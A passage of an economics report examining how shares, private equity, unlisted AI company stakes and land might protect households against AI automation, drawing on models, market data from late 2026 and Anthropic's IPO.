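4. A burst of innovation therefore leaves existing investors with a smaller part of the economy, even if they own every listed share.

Investors in the model pay more for shares in companies that are likely to create new products, because these shares do relatively well when innovation reduces the investors' other income. The higher price lowers the average return, which could help explain why shares in fast-growing companies have historically returned less than shares that were cheap relative to the company's assets.

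### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies the same idea to a sudden leap in AI. AI generated all of the paper except the preface. Chen supplied an outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. Chen warns that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written, but the share prices below do not depend on it.

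In the model, a leap raises total output by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of consumption, so the investor consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. Chen sets γ, the same measure as in the interest-rate formula, at 4, which makes an extra dollar worth about 3.2 times as much to the investor after the leap as before. AI shares are expensive because they pay the most after a leap, when investors most need the money.

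The table shows share prices as multiples of yearly dividends. In the last two columns, a fifth of the leaps cause human extinction.

| Yearly chance of a leap | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares, with extinction risk | Other shares, with extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Like other insurance, this protection costs money in years without a leap. With a 1% yearly chance of a leap and no extinction risk, $100 of AI shares pays $3.80 a year in dividends, compared with $7.50 for other shares. Prices are also very sensitive to beliefs about a leap. If investors lowered their estimate of its yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%, AI shares would lose 42% of their value and other shares 17%.

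The high price of AI shares depends on investors being unable to buy founders' stakes and other unlisted shares. If investors could buy them, they would insure themselves directly, and most of the price gap between AI shares and others would disappear.

Chen chose the model's numbers for illustration and did not estimate them. Chen also fixed the investor's loss in advance, regardless of how many AI shares the investor buys. The model can therefore explain why AI shares might be expensive, but not how well they would protect a particular household.

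For most households, the protection would be small. Suppose a household earns $70,000 a year in wages and owns $200,000 in shares that pay a 2% dividend, or $4,000 a year. If those dividends rose 3.2-fold, as AI dividends do in Chen's model, the household would receive $12,800 a year. It would need a 17.5-fold increase to replace its wages. Many households have no such protection, since only about 62% of American adults own any stock, according to a 2025 Gallup poll that Carbonaro cites.

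### Returns on shares exposed to AI

If investors buy AI shares as insurance, these shares should return less than others on average as long as no leap occurs. In 2024 and 2025 they returned more. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used records of 380 trillion tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write. The records came from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 models, and ran from January 2024 to April 2026. The study had three steps:

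1. Borri and colleagues combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure of growth in AI use.
2. Each week, they estimated how strongly every American company's share price had moved with that measure over the previous 13 weeks, apart from movements of the whole market.
3. They sorted the companies into five groups of about 680 by this exposure and compared the groups' returns over the following week. They repeated this for 108 weeks, up to March 2026.

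The most exposed companies returned 0.604% a week more than the least exposed, a gap that would compound to about 37% a year before trading costs. Yale University's *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens* (2026), a press release about an earlier version, gives the weekly gap as 0.64%. The table shows how the gap changes in other tests.

| Test | Weekly gap |
|---|---|
| Main result, with larger companies counting more | 0.604% |
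| All companies counting equally | 0.293% |
| Leaving out weeks with major AI releases | 0.343% |
| Exposure measured after allowing for chip shares | 0.350% |
| Exposure to use of closed models | 0.516% |
| Exposure to use of open-weight models | 0.230%, not statistically significant |
| Developed markets abroad | 0.100% |
| Emerging markets | 0.050%, not statistically significant |

Exposure here means that a company's shares tend to rise when AI use grows quickly. According to Yale University, this measures what investors expect, and the company may not be benefiting from AI yet. Retail was the most exposed industry, while health care had some of the most negative exposure, so the result extends beyond technology companies.

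The size of the gap is uncertain. Two years is a short period, so random variation alone means the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1% a week. Thirteen weeks of prices also give only a rough estimate of each company's exposure. After Borri and colleagues allowed for chip shares and the standard factors that predict returns, the gap was about 0.3% and no longer statistically significant. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global AI use, and its customers are disproportionately software developers.

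An index fund does not earn this gap, because it owns both the most and the least exposed companies. The insurance theory could also still be right despite this result, because it is about the returns investors expect. If AI repeatedly progresses faster than investors expected, AI shares can earn high returns for years even though their buyers expected low ones. Borri and colleagues suggest such changes in expectations as a possible explanation. In the five days around releases by leading AI developers, the most exposed companies gained 1.7% more than the least exposed.

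Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, tested whether investors expect companies to profit from replacing labor. They scored companies by how many of their workers' tasks generative AI could affect. After the release of ChatGPT, shares in high-scoring companies gained about 5% relative to shares in low-scoring ones, and the effect was stronger for companies that owned valuable data. Investors apparently expected high-scoring companies to keep some of the savings on labor, at least for a while.

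*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses financial news to measure companies' exposure to several groups of AI risks. Exposure to one group reliably predicted higher returns, but exposure to the group that includes job displacement and automation did not. That group also covers health care, energy demand and the environment, which could affect returns in opposite directions. The study therefore cannot show whether investors pay for protection against displacement alone.

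### When high share prices pay for real machines

AI shares could be overpriced and still leave the economy with more machines. Caballero models this possibility as follows:

1. Investors overestimate the return on AI capital, and share prices rise.
2. When the market values companies' equipment at more than its replacement cost, companies build more of it. Economists call the ratio of market value to replacement cost Tobin's q.
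3. The new capital shifts income toward its owners, who save a larger part of their income as they get richer. Their saving lowers the long-run interest rate, which makes it possible to sustain a larger amount of capital.
4. Actual returns disappoint investors, so their optimism fades and prices fall. If companies have already built enough, the lower interest rate keeps the new capital in use. If not, share prices crash, companies stop replacing worn-out equipment, and the economy returns to its starting point.

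The outcome depends on whether companies build faster than investors learn. In the model, the extra return that investors imagine shrinks over time according to

x = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

- x₀ is the extra yearly return they imagine at first.
- h₀ is how quickly they initially learn from disappointing results.
- t is the number of years since the boom began.

If investors initially imagine an extra 4% a year and h₀ is 0.2, they still imagine an extra 2% after five years. If h₀ is 1, they imagine only an extra 0.7% by then, and companies have had much less time to build while share prices are high.

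Tobin's q eventually returns to its normal level whether the boom succeeds or fails. Suppose that level is 1 and a data center costs $100 million to build. If the market values it at $150 million during the boom, someone who buys at that price loses a third of their money when q returns to 1, even if the data center keeps running. Owners as a group are richer after a successful boom because they have more capital, but they consumed less during the boom to fund it.

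Workers in the model own no shares, and their wages never fall below the starting level, even if the boom fails. This result assumes that the amount of human work a unit of AI capital can do stays the same. If that amount doubled and the exponent on capital in the production function were one third, wages in the model would be about 21% lower while firms are expanding their use of AI. The lasting benefit of a boom also depends on rich people saving more. Without that assumption, the economy normally has only one long-run outcome, and a boom cannot permanently change it. Caballero's numerical examples are illustrations, so they cannot show whether the real AI boom has passed the threshold.

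### The share market in late 2026

By October 2026, an S&P 500 index fund was already a large bet on AI. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies that together made up 48.68% of the index's value. That count includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, so the 29 companies that work directly on AI made up a smaller share.

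AI shares fell sharply soon afterward. The table shows Carbonaro's figures for October 6 to November 20.

| Index or company | Fall |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | nearly 12% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 18% |
| Alphabet | 23.7% |
| Meta | 24.1% |
| Nvidia | 47.5% |

If all other companies' share prices had stayed the same, the 41 AI-related companies would have had to lose about a quarter of their value on average to bring the S&P 500 down by 12%.

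Investors mainly feared that AI would not earn enough to cover spending on chips and data centers, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). Higher interest rates cannot explain the fall, because long-term Treasury yields were lower in late November than in early October. In Chen's model, a small drop in the perceived chance of a leap could cause losses of this size, but so could ordinary worries about profits. Share prices alone are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

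Part of Nvidia's loss came when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and was unrelated to demand for AI. He returned less than two weeks later. The shares rose 31.5% on the day of his return and fell 5.9% the next day. An index fund spreads this kind of risk over many companies, although not very well when a few of them make up so much of the index.

The market then recovered part of its losses. The week ending November 27 was Wall Street's best in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Even so, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). On December 1, the S&P 500 was 5.3% below its October record, and Nvidia was about 34% below its own.

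AI shares fell again on December 4, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months. The company was bringing in about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. The S&P 500 lost 1.47% and closed at 7,297, almost the same as a week earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.8%, partly because of a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its quarterly results. With an hour of trading left, more S&P 500 companies had risen than fallen, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

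### Global and national indexes

A national index covers only companies listed in one country, while automation could replace workers everywhere. A household in a country without successful AI companies could lose its wages, and its national index could fall as foreign competitors took customers from local companies.

Suppose country A has 60% of the world's stock market by value and country B has 40%. Suppose also that shares triple in the country whose companies win the AI race and halve in the other.

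| Outcome | Index of country A | Index of country B | Global index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A's companies win | +200% | −50% | +100% |
| Country B's companies win | −50% | +200% | +50% |

A global index never does as well as the winning country's index, but people who own the global index gain whichever country wins. This matters most to people who depend on wages, because they would have little to live on if they lost their savings and their jobs at the same time.

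Real global indexes are less balanced than this example. American companies make up more than half of the world's stock market, so the AI companies in the S&P 500 alone are roughly a quarter or more of a global index. Foreign shares may not reduce the bet on AI either. The Associated Press reported that Asian indexes had the world's largest losses on December 4 because they depend even more on AI. South Korea's exports had more than doubled in the year to November, largely because of demand for computer chips.

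A global index also misses unlisted companies and companies that do not yet exist. If the most valuable AI companies of the 2030s stay private for a long time, holders of listed shares in every country could own the businesses that those companies displace and receive almost none of the AI companies' profits.

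## Private equity and stakes in unlisted AI companies

The term "private equity" covers several kinds of ownership in companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies that may grow quickly or fail. Buyout funds take over mature companies, largely with borrowed money. Many families own a business outright and usually run it themselves. Full automation could make a few start-ups enormously valuable, while new competitors and higher interest rates could wipe out the owners' stake in an indebted software company. A dentist with her own practice could lose the income from her work but keep the building.

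### Venture stakes and the shift to private markets

A venture investor may own part of the company that displaces existing firms, and so gain from the displacement that hurts index funds. But most start-ups fail. Suppose ten of them, each worth $100 million, compete for one market. The winner ends up worth $3 billion and the others nothing. Someone with equal stakes in all ten triples their money, while someone with a stake in only one has a 90% chance of losing everything.

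Trammell and Patel argue that returns are moving to private markets, where only founders, early employees and large investors can earn them. They calculate that unlisted firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. A significant part of each year's economic growth comes from small firms that are typically private while they expand very fast, mostly by taking customers from established firms.

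The 19% is a rough measure. It includes family corporations and companies owned by buyout funds as well as start-ups. In a footnote, Trammell and Patel cite two Federal Reserve series, one for the value of closely held shares and one for corporate assets. If they divided the first by the second, the result could rise when closely held shares grow in value faster than corporate assets, even if no company leaves the stock market.

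The main cause, in their view, is that companies' value increasingly depends on intangibles, such as secret methods and software, which outsiders find hard to judge. Suppose half of all start-ups are worth $150 a share and half are worth $50, and only investors who can inspect the technology can tell them apart. Small investors would pay at most $100 a share for a start-up picked at random. The owners of a good one would rather sell to a fund that can check its quality and pay up to $150. Mostly weak start-ups would then offer shares to the public, and small investors would learn to pay closer to $50. A good start-up could publish its methods to prove its value, but competitors would copy them.

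Extreme inequality could strengthen the trend toward companies staying private. Companies accept the costs of going public because it gives them access to many more investors. If a few people owned almost everything, the savings of everyone else would hardly justify those costs.

Trammell and Patel accept that AI could also reverse the trend by making it cheaper to value intangibles or to pool small savings. Governments could make it easier to go public, or let banks invest deposits more freely.

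A company that needs more money than private investors will provide also has a reason to list. The rocket company SpaceX raised a record $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic broke that record five months later.

### Who gained from Anthropic before it went public

Amazon went public in 1997 at a value of about $440 million and passed $2 trillion in 2024, so stock-market investors could share in almost all of its growth. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in a March 2025 funding round, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026). At its offering price of $83 a share, it was already worth about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion counting employees' stock options and notes that Amazon can convert into shares.

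The table shows what the main holdings were worth at the offering price.

| Holder | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|
| Employees, through options and share grants | almost $250 billion |
| Amazon | $161 billion |
| Google | $147 billion |
| The seven founders | about $139 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | $93.5 billion |

The employees' figure comes from Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). The employees' options let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91. According to Anthropic (2026), the public bought 1.127 billion shares, about 8.5% of the company.

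Venture funds also did well, although none of Anthropic's more than 400 venture investors owned over 5%. Two of the largest winners, Menlo and Lightspeed, each held a stake worth $25 billion after the IPO (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Iconiq, which had invested more than $6 billion since 2025, held a stake worth over $26 billion.

Index funds received part of the gain through their shares in Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts the two companies' paper profit at roughly $260 billion. That equals 0.35% of the $74 trillion in corporate shares that American households owned in mid-2026. Even if all the profit had gone to American households, a household with $100,000 in shares would have gained about $350 on average.

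The listing therefore supports Trammell and Patel's claim that ordinary savers miss the fastest growth. It also shows that large investors' gains are limited, because founders and employees held more of the value than Amazon and Google did. Trammell and Patel point out that such new fortunes keep the biggest investors of the past from ending up with all the wealth. If machines founded and staffed new companies, investors would also get the share that now goes to founders and employees.

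Suppliers can also profit from an AI company without owning a stake in it. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it needs the computing power. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which keep a fee. Trammell and Patel expect most of the profit from AI to go to the owners of things that AI needs, as happened with earlier technologies. Index funds share in that profit when those owners are listed companies.

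### Anthropic's shares after the listing

Anyone could buy Anthropic's shares from November 19, 2026, but the price depended heavily on the day.

| Date | Price | Compared with the offering price | Compared with the first trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, offering price | $83.00 | | −26% |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% | −13% |
| Low in the week of November 23 | $73.85 | −11% | −34% |
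| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% | −5% |
| December 4 | about $120 | +45% | +8% |

The low and the November 30 price come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The gain by December 4 comes from Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). The shares first fell below the offering price on November 24, according to CP24's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026).

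Many small investors cannot buy at the offering price and must pay the market price. Most Vanguard customers who choose their own investments did not buy Anthropic's shares, according to Almazora's *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (2026). Revell's *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026) explains that index funds and retirement plans would add the shares over time. Two weeks of trading cannot show whether late buyers overpaid, but their investment differs from that of early backers. Another 24-fold rise in Anthropic's total valuation, like the one in the 20 months before the listing, would bring it to about $36 trillion, more than a year of US output.

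Unlisted stakes can also perform poorly, and they may be harder to sell than listed shares. OpenAI, which was still private in early December, had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering its target, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). A listed company's share price falls within minutes of such news, while the reported value of a private stake may not change until the next funding round.

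### Buyouts and borrowed money

A buyout fund typically pays for a company partly with its investors' money and partly with loans that the company itself must repay. Suppose a fund buys a company that earns $100 million a year before interest. It pays $1.2 billion, or 12 times earnings, half of it borrowed at a floating rate of 9%.

The table compares four changes, leaving out taxes. In the case where interest rates rise, the loan's rate is 13% and buyers pay only nine times earnings for the company. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

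| | At purchase | Higher rates | Earnings fall 30% | Both | Earnings rise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings before interest | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 150 |
| Interest | 54 | 78 | 54 | 78 | 54 |
| Left after interest | 46 | 22 | 16 | −8 | 96 |
| Value of the company | 1,200 | 900 | 840 | 630 | 1,800 |
| Debt | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Value of the fund's stake | 600 | 300 | 240 | 30 | 1,200 |

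Higher interest rates and lower earnings together would cost the fund 95% of its investment, compared with 47.5% if it had bought the company without debt. The company would also be unable to pay its interest. The debt also lets the fund double its money if automation cuts the company's costs and competitors do not force it to lower its prices. Higher interest rates would hurt even a company that automation does not affect.

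The lender can earn only the agreed interest but can lose much of the loan. If the company's earnings fell by half to $50 million and buyers paid nine times earnings, the company would be worth $450 million, and the lender would lose a quarter of its $600 million loan. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies in place of banks, make many of these loans. Because the interest rate floats, the loans lose much less value than long-term bonds when rates rise. Default is the larger danger, and higher rates make it more likely.

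### Software companies and private loans

Buyout funds bought many software companies between 2019 and 2022, when interest rates were low. Customers usually renewed their subscriptions every year, so lenders considered the income safe enough to support large debts.

AI could reduce the value of the software companies that private equity funds own. If machines can write software cheaply, rivals can reproduce a program for much less than it originally cost, or customers can build their own. Many software companies also charge for each employee who uses the product, so they would lose revenue if their customers replaced staff with machines. Companies that own data or records that customers cannot easily move would be safer.

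A private equity fund can lose its entire stake in a company within a few years. Vista Equity Partners led a buyout of Pluralsight, which sells online courses for programmers, for about $3.5 billion in 2021, and Pluralsight's lenders took it over in 2024. Slower growth and higher interest rates were enough to cause this, even without full automation.

In early 2026, investors began to worry about AI's effect on the whole industry. In February, software shares fell sharply after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work, and shares in several managers of private loans also fell. Later that month, the lender Blue Owl ended regular quarterly withdrawals from one of its funds for individual investors. It also sold about $1.4 billion of loans from three funds at close to face value.

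That price suggests that large investors did not expect heavy losses on those loans. It is less informative about the weakest borrowers, whose loans are harder to sell. The withdrawals raise a separate problem, because a fund cannot quickly turn loans lasting several years into cash. A saver who loses a job may therefore be unable to get money out, even if the fund's loans are sound.

### Family businesses

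The profit of a family business usually combines pay for the owner's work with a return on the owner's capital. Suppose a dentist's practice earns $250,000 a year, and hiring another dentist to do her work would cost $190,000. Only the remaining $60,000 is a return on the equipment, the premises and the practice's reputation. At a discount rate of 12% and with no growth, a buyer would pay $500,000 for the practice, twice its annual profit.

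If machines learned to do dental work for $20,000 a year, the dentist's practice could at first earn $230,000 a year without her. Competition would then lower prices until the $190,000 that had paid for her work was gone. She might keep the remaining $60,000 if her location was hard to match or patients trusted her. If patients could get equally good treatment at home, she would lose much of that too.

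*Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much of private firms' profit depends on the owner, using tax records that link 11 million American firms to their owners. Profit at firms with high-earning owners fell by three quarters after the owner retired or died early. Smith and colleagues therefore classify about three quarters of this profit as income from the owners' human capital. Some of that income comes from contacts and reputation, which machines might not replace as easily as skills.

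A family that owns a business could have far less protection against automation than it appears to have from its tax return. Its wages, savings and debts may also be tied to a single firm. However, the $16.8 trillion that American households hold in unincorporated businesses includes a great deal of rental property, which produces income with little work by the owner. A farm or hotel on valuable land would also keep more of its value than an accounting firm in a rented office.

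### What ordinary savers can buy

US law limits many private investments to people with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. Anyone can buy shares in some funds that hold private stakes, because the funds trade on the stock market, but the price may be much higher than the stakes are worth. Destiny Tech100, a fund with shares in SpaceX and OpenAI, briefly traded at around 20 times the value of its holdings in April 2024. Even if the holdings had later grown tenfold, a buyer at that price would have lost money if the fund's price had fallen to the value of its holdings.

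Employers' retirement plans may soon offer another route. Workers with a 401(k) account choose from investments that their employer selects, and employers have mostly avoided private assets for fear of lawsuits. On December 8, 2026, the Labor Department finalized a rule that gives employers more legal protection, according to Almazora's *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments* (2026). Whoever selects the investments must consider six factors:

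- performance
- fees
- liquidity, or how easily savers can get their money out
- valuation
- the benchmark for judging performance
- complexity

If they make a reasonable judgment and act on it, courts should defer to them. The rule does not require any plan to offer private assets. It takes effect 65 days after official publication, which officials expected on December 10, so employers could rely on it from about mid-February 2027.

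Private assets would probably reach workers inside target-date funds, which shift toward safer investments as retirement approaches and are the default investment in many plans. According to The Rupture Brief's *Labor Department Shields 401(k) Sponsors That Add Private Equity and Crypto* (2026), several managers are considering funds with 5 to 15% in private markets, which would add 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points to yearly costs, or about 1% a year on the private portion.

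Employers are interested in such investments but have not committed to them. In a survey described in Randall's *Alternatives gain traction in 401(k) plans as DOL rules open the door* (2026), 44% of plan sponsors wanted to know more, and confusion about fees persisted. In *Trump finalizes private equity bailout using workers’ 401(k)s* (2026), the campaign group Private Equity Stakeholder Project calls the rule a rescue for struggling funds. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade group, cites its own research that a 20% private allocation over 40 years of saving would have left the median worker with a materially larger balance. Any such result depends on the returns private funds earn after fees.

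Traditional private funds often charge 2% of investors' money each year plus 20% of the profit. If a fund's investments return 12% a year, the annual fee reduces that to 10% and the profit share reduces it to roughly 8%. A low-fee index fund would leave investors with the same return if its listed shares returned slightly more than 8%.

Measured returns after fees vary with the period. *Private Equity Performance* (Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan, 2014) studied nearly 1,400 American funds and found that buyout funds beat the S&P 500 by more than 3 percentage points a year on average. Venture funds beat listed shares in the 1990s but trailed them in the 2000s. *An Inconvenient Fact* (Phalippou, 2020) found that private equity funds had returned about the same as listed shares since at least 2006. The later result is more relevant to new savers, because far more money is now available to buy the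 companies that buyout funds want. Neither study covers the gains from AI start-ups in 2025 and 2026, which went to a small number of funds.

A modest holding of private assets would replace little of a worker's lost pay, even if it included some of the most successful AI companies. Suppose a worker has $100,000 in a target-date fund with 10% in private assets, of which $2,000 is in AI start-ups and $8,000 is in buyouts and private loans. If the start-ups grew tenfold and the buyouts and loans lost half their value, the worker would gain $14,000, or about ten weeks of pay at $70,000 a year.

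## Land

Land seems safer from displacement than shares because a new company can take customers from its rivals, but nobody can build a second plot of land in the same place. Real estate makes up more than half of household wealth in 27 of 29 OECD countries, according to *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (Hirano and Toda, 2024). That includes buildings, which people can build more of. The value of the land itself depends on how much rent it earns and how buyers discount that rent.

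### Ricardo's theory of rent

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the English economist David Ricardo defined rent as payment for the soil's "original and indestructible powers," which excludes payment for barns, drains or fences. In his main example, the same amount of labor and capital produces 100 quarters of grain (an old measure of volume) on the best land, 90 on the second-best and 80 on the worst.

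As long as the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent, because a farmer can use another equally good field for free. Once people also need the second-best land, which yields 90 quarters of grain instead of 100, a farmer will pay up to 10 quarters to use the best land. If people also need the worst land, which yields 80, rent rises to 20 quarters on the best land and 10 on the second-best. Rent is what remains after the other inputs have received what they could earn on the poorest land in use.

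The same reasoning applies to a single field. Suppose a farmer invests four equal amounts of capital in it, which add 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters to the harvest. The last amount only just pays for itself, so the landlord receives what each of the other three produces above 70, a total of 60 quarters. A better farming method then increases the harvest from each amount by 25 quarters.

| | Harvest | Rent |
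|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 340 | 60 |
| After, if people want all the extra grain | 440 | 60 |
| After, if people want no more grain than before | 345 | 30 |

In the last case, the farmer stops investing the fourth amount, and rent halves even though the land has become more productive. Ricardo expected population growth to eventually raise rents again. He also observed that a country's wealth often grows fastest while rents are flat or falling.

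In "The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth," a chapter of his 1879 book *Progress and Poverty*, the American reformer Henry George argued that if machines ended the need for labor entirely, wages and interest would disappear and "rent would take everything." He reasoned that people's desires have no limit, so they use any labor they save to produce more, which takes more land. He gave the example of a rich man in his city who used at least a thousand times as much land as when he was poor.

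Robots that do all the work are capital, so their owners would earn income for as long as robots were scarce. George missed this because he assumed that capital would be as useless as labor in such an economy. He also assumed that each improvement pushes production onto worse land. In his example, an improvement lowers the yield at which land is worth using from 20 to 18. If there is plenty of land with a yield of 19, production spreads no further than that, and landowners share the gain with workers and owners of capital. But if land yielding 19 or 18 is scarce, production moves to even worse land, and landowners gain more than the entire increase in output.

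### When rent grows faster than output

Whether rent grows as fast as the economy depends on how easily other inputs can replace land. If land takes the place of labor in the production function described earlier, and K stands for all other inputs, one more acre adds (1 − a)(Y/N)^(1/σ) to output, where N is the number of acres. Because N is fixed, rent rises in proportion to Y^(1/σ).

The table shows what happens if output grows tenfold and land initially receives 5% of income.

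| Elasticity between land and other inputs | Rent | Land's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 50% |
| 1 | 10 times | 5% |
| 1.25 | 6.3 times | 3.2% |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 1.6% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, landowners would eventually receive all income, as George predicted. But growth would also stop, because output could never exceed 20 times its original level, however many machines people built. Technology that made land more productive could raise this limit. At the same elasticity, doubling each acre's productivity halves the rent at any given level of output, much like the improvement in Ricardo's example.

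The available estimates of the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs are above 1, but they cover only real estate, where builders can replace land by adding floors. Hirano and Toda cite one study that found an elasticity of 1.16 for homes and 1.39 for commercial buildings in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and another that found about 1.25 for Chicago and Berlin. Older estimates are lower, probably because of measurement error. None of these estimates measure how easily a fully automated economy could replace land in growing food or collecting sunlight.

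### Rent and spending on automated goods

People also want land for its own sake, for instance to live somewhere pleasant. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models how automation affects the rent they pay for it. People in the model have a basic resource that they can consume directly or turn into automated goods. Total rent is

R = k(M − qX)

- R is the total rent on a good in fixed supply, such as land.
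- M is the total amount of the basic resource, in which the model measures all prices.
- q is the price of automated goods and X the quantity, so qX is total spending on them.
- k is how much people spend on land for each unit of the resource they consume directly.

The formula holds because people directly consume whatever part of the resource does not go into automated goods, M − qX, and their preferences make them spend a constant multiple of that amount on land. Rent therefore rises only if automation reduces total spending on automated goods, and a lower price alone is not enough.

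In the table, M is 100 and k is 0.2.

| | Price of automated goods | Quantity | Spending on them | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Price halves, quantity rises 20% | 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 14 |
| Price halves, quantity triples | 0.50 | 150 | 75 | 5 |

In the second row, spending on automated goods falls by 40%, and people use some of the savings to bid for land. In the third row, people buy so many more automated goods at the lower price that spending on them rises by 50%, and rent halves. Landowners can still buy as many automated goods as before, because the price of those goods has also halved, but they can afford less of everything else.

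Rent rises or falls depending on how quickly an extra unit of automated goods loses value as people get more of them. If it loses more than half its value when the quantity doubles, spending on these goods falls and rent rises. If it loses less than half, spending on them rises and rent falls. This rate of decline is γ from the interest-rate formula, applied only to automated goods, and a loss of exactly half corresponds to a value of 1. Patel suspects that AI has reversed the long decline in computing's share of spending. If so, computing may have moved from the first case to the second.

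Land ownership also only partly determines how much land a household uses. In Song's model, a household's share of land use is a weighted average of its share of land ownership and its share of everyone's other purchasing power left after spending on automated goods. With k at 0.2, the weights are one sixth and five sixths. A family with 0.6% of the land but only 0.12% of the other purchasing power would use 0.2% of the land and rent out the rest of its land to pay for other things.

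Song's model leaves out two reasons rent might rise much more. It holds the amount of the basic resource fixed, so rent in the example could at most double, even if people stopped buying automated goods. It also assumes that automated goods require no land, whereas real factories, mines and solar panels do. This is why George could argue that unlimited desires raise rent, while Song finds that a strong desire for automated goods lowers it. Song's numbers are illustrations, so they don't establish which effect would be larger.

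### Rent and the interest rate

Fast-growing rent may not raise the price of land if interest rates also rise. The table uses the formula P = D/(r − g) to calculate the price of land that will earn $10,000 in rent next year. After automation, the economy grows by 10% a year, and rent grows by 10% divided by the elasticity.

| | Discount rate | Growth of rent | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 5% | 2% | $333,000 |
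| Elasticity of 2 | 11% | 5% | $167,000 |
| Elasticity of 1.25 | 11% | 8% | $333,000 |
| Elasticity of 1 | 11% | 10% | $1,000,000 |

At an elasticity of 2, the land loses half its value even though its rent grows more than twice as fast as before. An owner who never sells would still be better off, since the rent would be 2.7 times as high after 20 years, but the economy would be 6.7 times as large. The land would keep its price only if next year's rent doubled to $20,000.

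The million-dollar price is very sensitive to small changes because it depends on a gap of only one percentage point between the discount rate and rent growth. If buyers wanted two more points of return for risk, the price would drop back to $333,000. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula would give rent growth of 20%, which is well above the discount rate, so there would be no finite price. Rent could not grow that fast for long, since the shortage of land would soon slow the economy.

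### Prices above the value of future rents

The present-value formula assumes that buyers pay only for future rents. Hirano and Toda argue that land can cost more than that even if every buyer is rational. In their model:

1. Young people earn wages and save a fixed fraction of them by buying land from the old, so the price of land grows as fast as wages.
2. Technology makes labor more productive faster than it makes land more productive.
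3. Because the elasticity between land and labor is above 1, rents grow more slowly than wages.
4. The price therefore keeps rising relative to rent, and buyers increasingly rely on selling the land to the next generation.

For example, suppose land costs 25 times its yearly rent, and its price grows with wages at 3% a year while rents grow at 1%. After 100 years, the land costs about 178 times its yearly rent at that time. The interest rate in the model is always at least as high as the growth rate of land prices, so future rents are then worth at most about 50 times the yearly rent. Buyers pay the remaining 128 times the yearly rent only because they expect to resell the land.

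Economists call this extra value a rational bubble. In *Rational Bubbles* (2024), Hirano and Toda explain a test for one in an economy without economy-wide risk. The test is to divide the asset's rent by its price in each future year and add up the results. There is a bubble if the sum is finite and none if it is infinite. For example, the sum is infinite if rent stays at 4% of the price, but finite if that percentage starts at 4% and shrinks by a fiftieth of its value each year.

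Critics reply that the price-to-rent ratio does not rise forever in real data. Hirano and Hori (2025), in *A Macroeconomic Model with Rational Exuberance*, show that the ratio was mostly stable for American housing and Japanese land, apart from sharp rises in the 2000s for American housing and in the 1980s for Japanese land. They model bubbles that buyers expect to burst eventually, after which the ratio stabilizes again.

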